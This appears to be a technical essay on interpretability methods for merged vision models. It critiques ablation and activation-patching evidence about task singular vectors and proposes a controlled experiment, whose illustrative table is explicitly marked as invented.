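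Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *PACT* that fine-tuned models rely heavily on the pretrained part of their weights. They took the 15 leading input directions of each pretrained weight matrix in ViT-B-16, excluded any part that overlapped with a task's top eight singular vectors, and deleted the rest from the model fine-tuned on that task. This removed 1.17% of the dimensions. Accuracy on GTSRB fell from 99.92% to 1.91%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 99.86%.

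Shi and colleagues conclude that the deleted directions hold knowledge critical to each task. But their random directions came from outside the 15 leading ones, so the control matches the number of deleted directions but not their size. The results also look like general damage, because accuracy on FashionMNIST, KMNIST, STL10 and SVHN, which have ten classes each, ended between 7% and 12%, about what guessing would give.

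The directions deleted for different tasks also overlapped heavily. In one layer, the lowest overlap between two tasks was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas two unrelated 15-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would overlap by only about 0.02. Shi and colleagues nonetheless take this overlap as a sign that each task depends on different directions. Showing that a direction matters to one task in particular would require deleting it and testing the other tasks too.

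Removing part of the weight change from a merged model can also improve its accuracy on a task. Shi and colleagues merged models for GTSRB and MNIST, and the merged model's accuracy on GTSRB was 91.55%. They then reset fewer than 2% of the weights, chosen for their importance to GTSRB, to their pretrained values. Accuracy on GTSRB rose to 93.47%, presumably because the reset undid some of the damage from MNIST's weight change.

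No published study appears to have removed individually labelled task singular vectors from a merged model and measured the effect on every task. *AdaRank* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. It left one of the eight tasks out of a merged ViT-B-32, added back a single singular component from that task, and measured the change in loss (the error that training minimizes) on all eight tasks. It repeated this for different components and tasks.

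Some of the strongest components raised the total loss, the interference described earlier. Components from MNIST improved performance on SVHN, which has the same digits in a different style, and hurt performance on DTD. This suggests that at least some of them concern digits rather than white strokes on black. But Lee and colleagues didn't label the components, so we can't tell whether those with a readable label behave differently from the rest.

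Their follow-up analysis explains why a control must have a similar singular value. If $g$ is the slope of the loss along a component of unit strength and $h$ is its curvature, adding the component changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \sigma g + \tfrac12\sigma^2 h .$$

A component with a singular value of 4 therefore has twice the first term and four times the second term of a component with a value of 2, even if $g$ and $h$ are the same for both. When Lee and colleagues gave all components the same strength, the harmful ones were spread almost evenly over the ranking instead of clustering near the top. So comparing a labelled top component with a random weak one would mostly measure the difference in their strength.

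### How an intervention can mislead

Changing a direction can have a large and specific effect even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another.

Suppose a layer's activations have two coordinates. The first is 4 for car photographs and 0 for all other images, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every image, but increasing it would raise the car score by the same amount. The layer therefore contributes nothing to recognizing cars.

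The diagonal direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$ combines the first coordinate, which varies with cars but doesn't affect the car score, with the second, which affects the score but normally never varies. Makelov and colleagues call these "disconnected" and "dormant". A car photograph has the activation (4, 0), with a component of 2.83 along $v$. Copying this component into a satellite photograph's activation, (0, 0), gives (2, 2), so the car score rises by 2. Removing it from the car photograph gives (2, −2), so the score falls by 2. Both results make $v$ look like a car direction, even though the score changes only because the edits move the dormant coordinate.

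Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The model has to complete the sentence with "Mary", and its preference for the right name depends partly on the order of the names. They trained a direction in one MLP's hidden layer to change the answer. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole hidden layer increased it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

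Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point to a toy network from the original paper that has the hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. Only the third activation carries the input to the output, so it is obviously the right direction to patch. Patching it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ correctly changes the output to 5. But removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains gives only 1.8, so the check would reject a correct direction.

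Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result weak because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift in preference matters even when it rarely changes the answer, since several components can contribute to one answer.

The objection to the check seems right, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their toy network the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates. But comparing the direction with the whole layer doesn't require splitting the direction. If patching a direction has a large effect and patching the entire layer has none, the rest of the layer normally cancels that effect. Whether one calls this an illusion or a hidden ability, the direction's effect overstates what the layer contributes on ordinary inputs.

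The same can happen with singular vectors, although nobody trains them to have a large effect. Consider the task matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.55 & 0.55\\ 0.55 & 0.55\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.45 & -0.45\\ -0.45 & 0.45\end{pmatrix},$$

where the two parts have singular values of 1.1 and 0.9. Suppose a car photograph arrives as (4, 0) and later layers read the car score from the second output coordinate. The first part adds 2.2 to the score and the second subtracts 1.8, so the whole matrix adds only 0.4. Removing the first part alone costs 2.2 points, more than five times what removing the entire matrix would cost.

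Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a general version of this for activation patching. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together have an opposing effect. In a language model judging film reviews, patching one trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. Across their experiments, training the direction to match the network's own effect, rather than to produce a larger one, removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction represents a concept. The SVD doesn't select for large effects, but a researcher who tests hundreds of vectors and publishes the one with the most dramatic effect does.

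A direction can have a function even if removing it has no effect. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component is removed. In a merged model, the weight changes from SVHN might similarly take over when a direction from MNIST is removed.

### An experiment on labelled directions

The eight-task benchmark already has everything needed for a direct test on ViT-B-32.

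1. Merge the eight tasks with TSV-Merge. Each weight matrix then contains 768 added parts, 96 from each task, and one can subtract any of them exactly.
2. Decode the vectors as they are after orthogonalization, using late-layer matrices whose vectors lie in the residual stream. Ask a judge who doesn't know which task a vector came from to assign each label to one of the eight domains or to none. Fix these assignments before measuring any accuracy.
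3. Pair each labelled part with controls from the same weight matrix that have nearly the same singular value. At least one should come from the same task but have an unrelated label.
4. Remove one part at a time, test all eight tasks, and restore the part before removing the next.

On images of the labelled domain, the controls should also shift the layer's output about as far as the labelled part does, so their typical value of $\sigma_j |v_j\cdot x|$ should be similar to that of the labelled part.

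Removing even a perfect "car" direction might not lower accuracy on the usual Cars test, because the only possible answers are 196 car models and the vision model never has to decide whether the image shows a car. A second test should let it choose among the 758 classes of all eight tasks. If it then mistakes cars for street scenes or traffic signs, the direction helped it recognize cars in general, and if it confuses one car model with another, the direction helped it tell car models apart.

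The table gives invented results for this second test. All three parts have the same singular value. The first number in each cell is the percentage-point drop in accuracy on Cars, and the second is the average drop on the other seven tasks.

| Part removed | The label is right | Only the source task matters | Only size matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Cars, labelled "car" | 1.2 / 0.1 | 1.2 / 0.1 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
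| From Cars, labelled "island" | 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 1.2 |
| From SUN397, labelled "car park" | 0.7 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 1.1 |

The first row alone isn't enough to tell a correct label from an effect of the source task. Any strong part of the Cars matrix may help with cars because training on cars produced it. The "island" part tests whether the label predicts anything beyond this effect. The "car park" part is a better test, because its label predicts harm to a task that it didn't come from. If every part harms every task about equally, as in the last column, the directions are salient but their labels don't predict what they do.

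Real results would be less tidy, partly because the domains overlap. A direction labelled "digit" should affect both MNIST and SVHN, so harm to SVHN would support the label. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar cross-task table for language models. Removing components for particular word translations left accuracy on country facts and verb forms at 100%, while accuracy on other translations fell to 83%. Removing components for verb forms was much less specific, with accuracy on the three tasks falling to as low as 62–73%.

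The effect of a single part would probably be small, but comparing the answers image by image can make it detectable. Suppose removing a part turns 60 correct answers on Cars into errors and corrects 30 others. With 8,041 test images, accuracy falls by 0.37 percentage points. But if the 90 changes were equally likely to go either way, the two counts would typically differ by about 9 or 10, so a difference of 30 is unlikely to be chance. The loss would be an even more sensitive measure. Removing several parts with the same label together would also help detect functions they share.

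Removing all 96 Cars parts from the same matrix would also help guard against misleading effects. If this harms Cars less than removing the "car" part alone, the other parts were offsetting its effect, as in the two-by-two example.

The other is to replace a part's contribution with its average over a dataset instead of removing it. Let $\mu$ be the average input for that dataset. The layer's output then changes by

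$$-\sigma_j\,(v_j\cdot x - v_j\cdot\mu)\,u_j .$$

Suppose every MNIST image has a component of 10 along the white-on-black direction discussed earlier. Removing that component shifts every image by the same amount, which could disrupt later layers and reduce accuracy on MNIST. Replacing it with its average over MNIST images would change nothing, because the average is also 10. If removing the component lowers accuracy on MNIST but averaging it doesn't, the model depends on the constant contribution but doesn't use the direction to distinguish digits.
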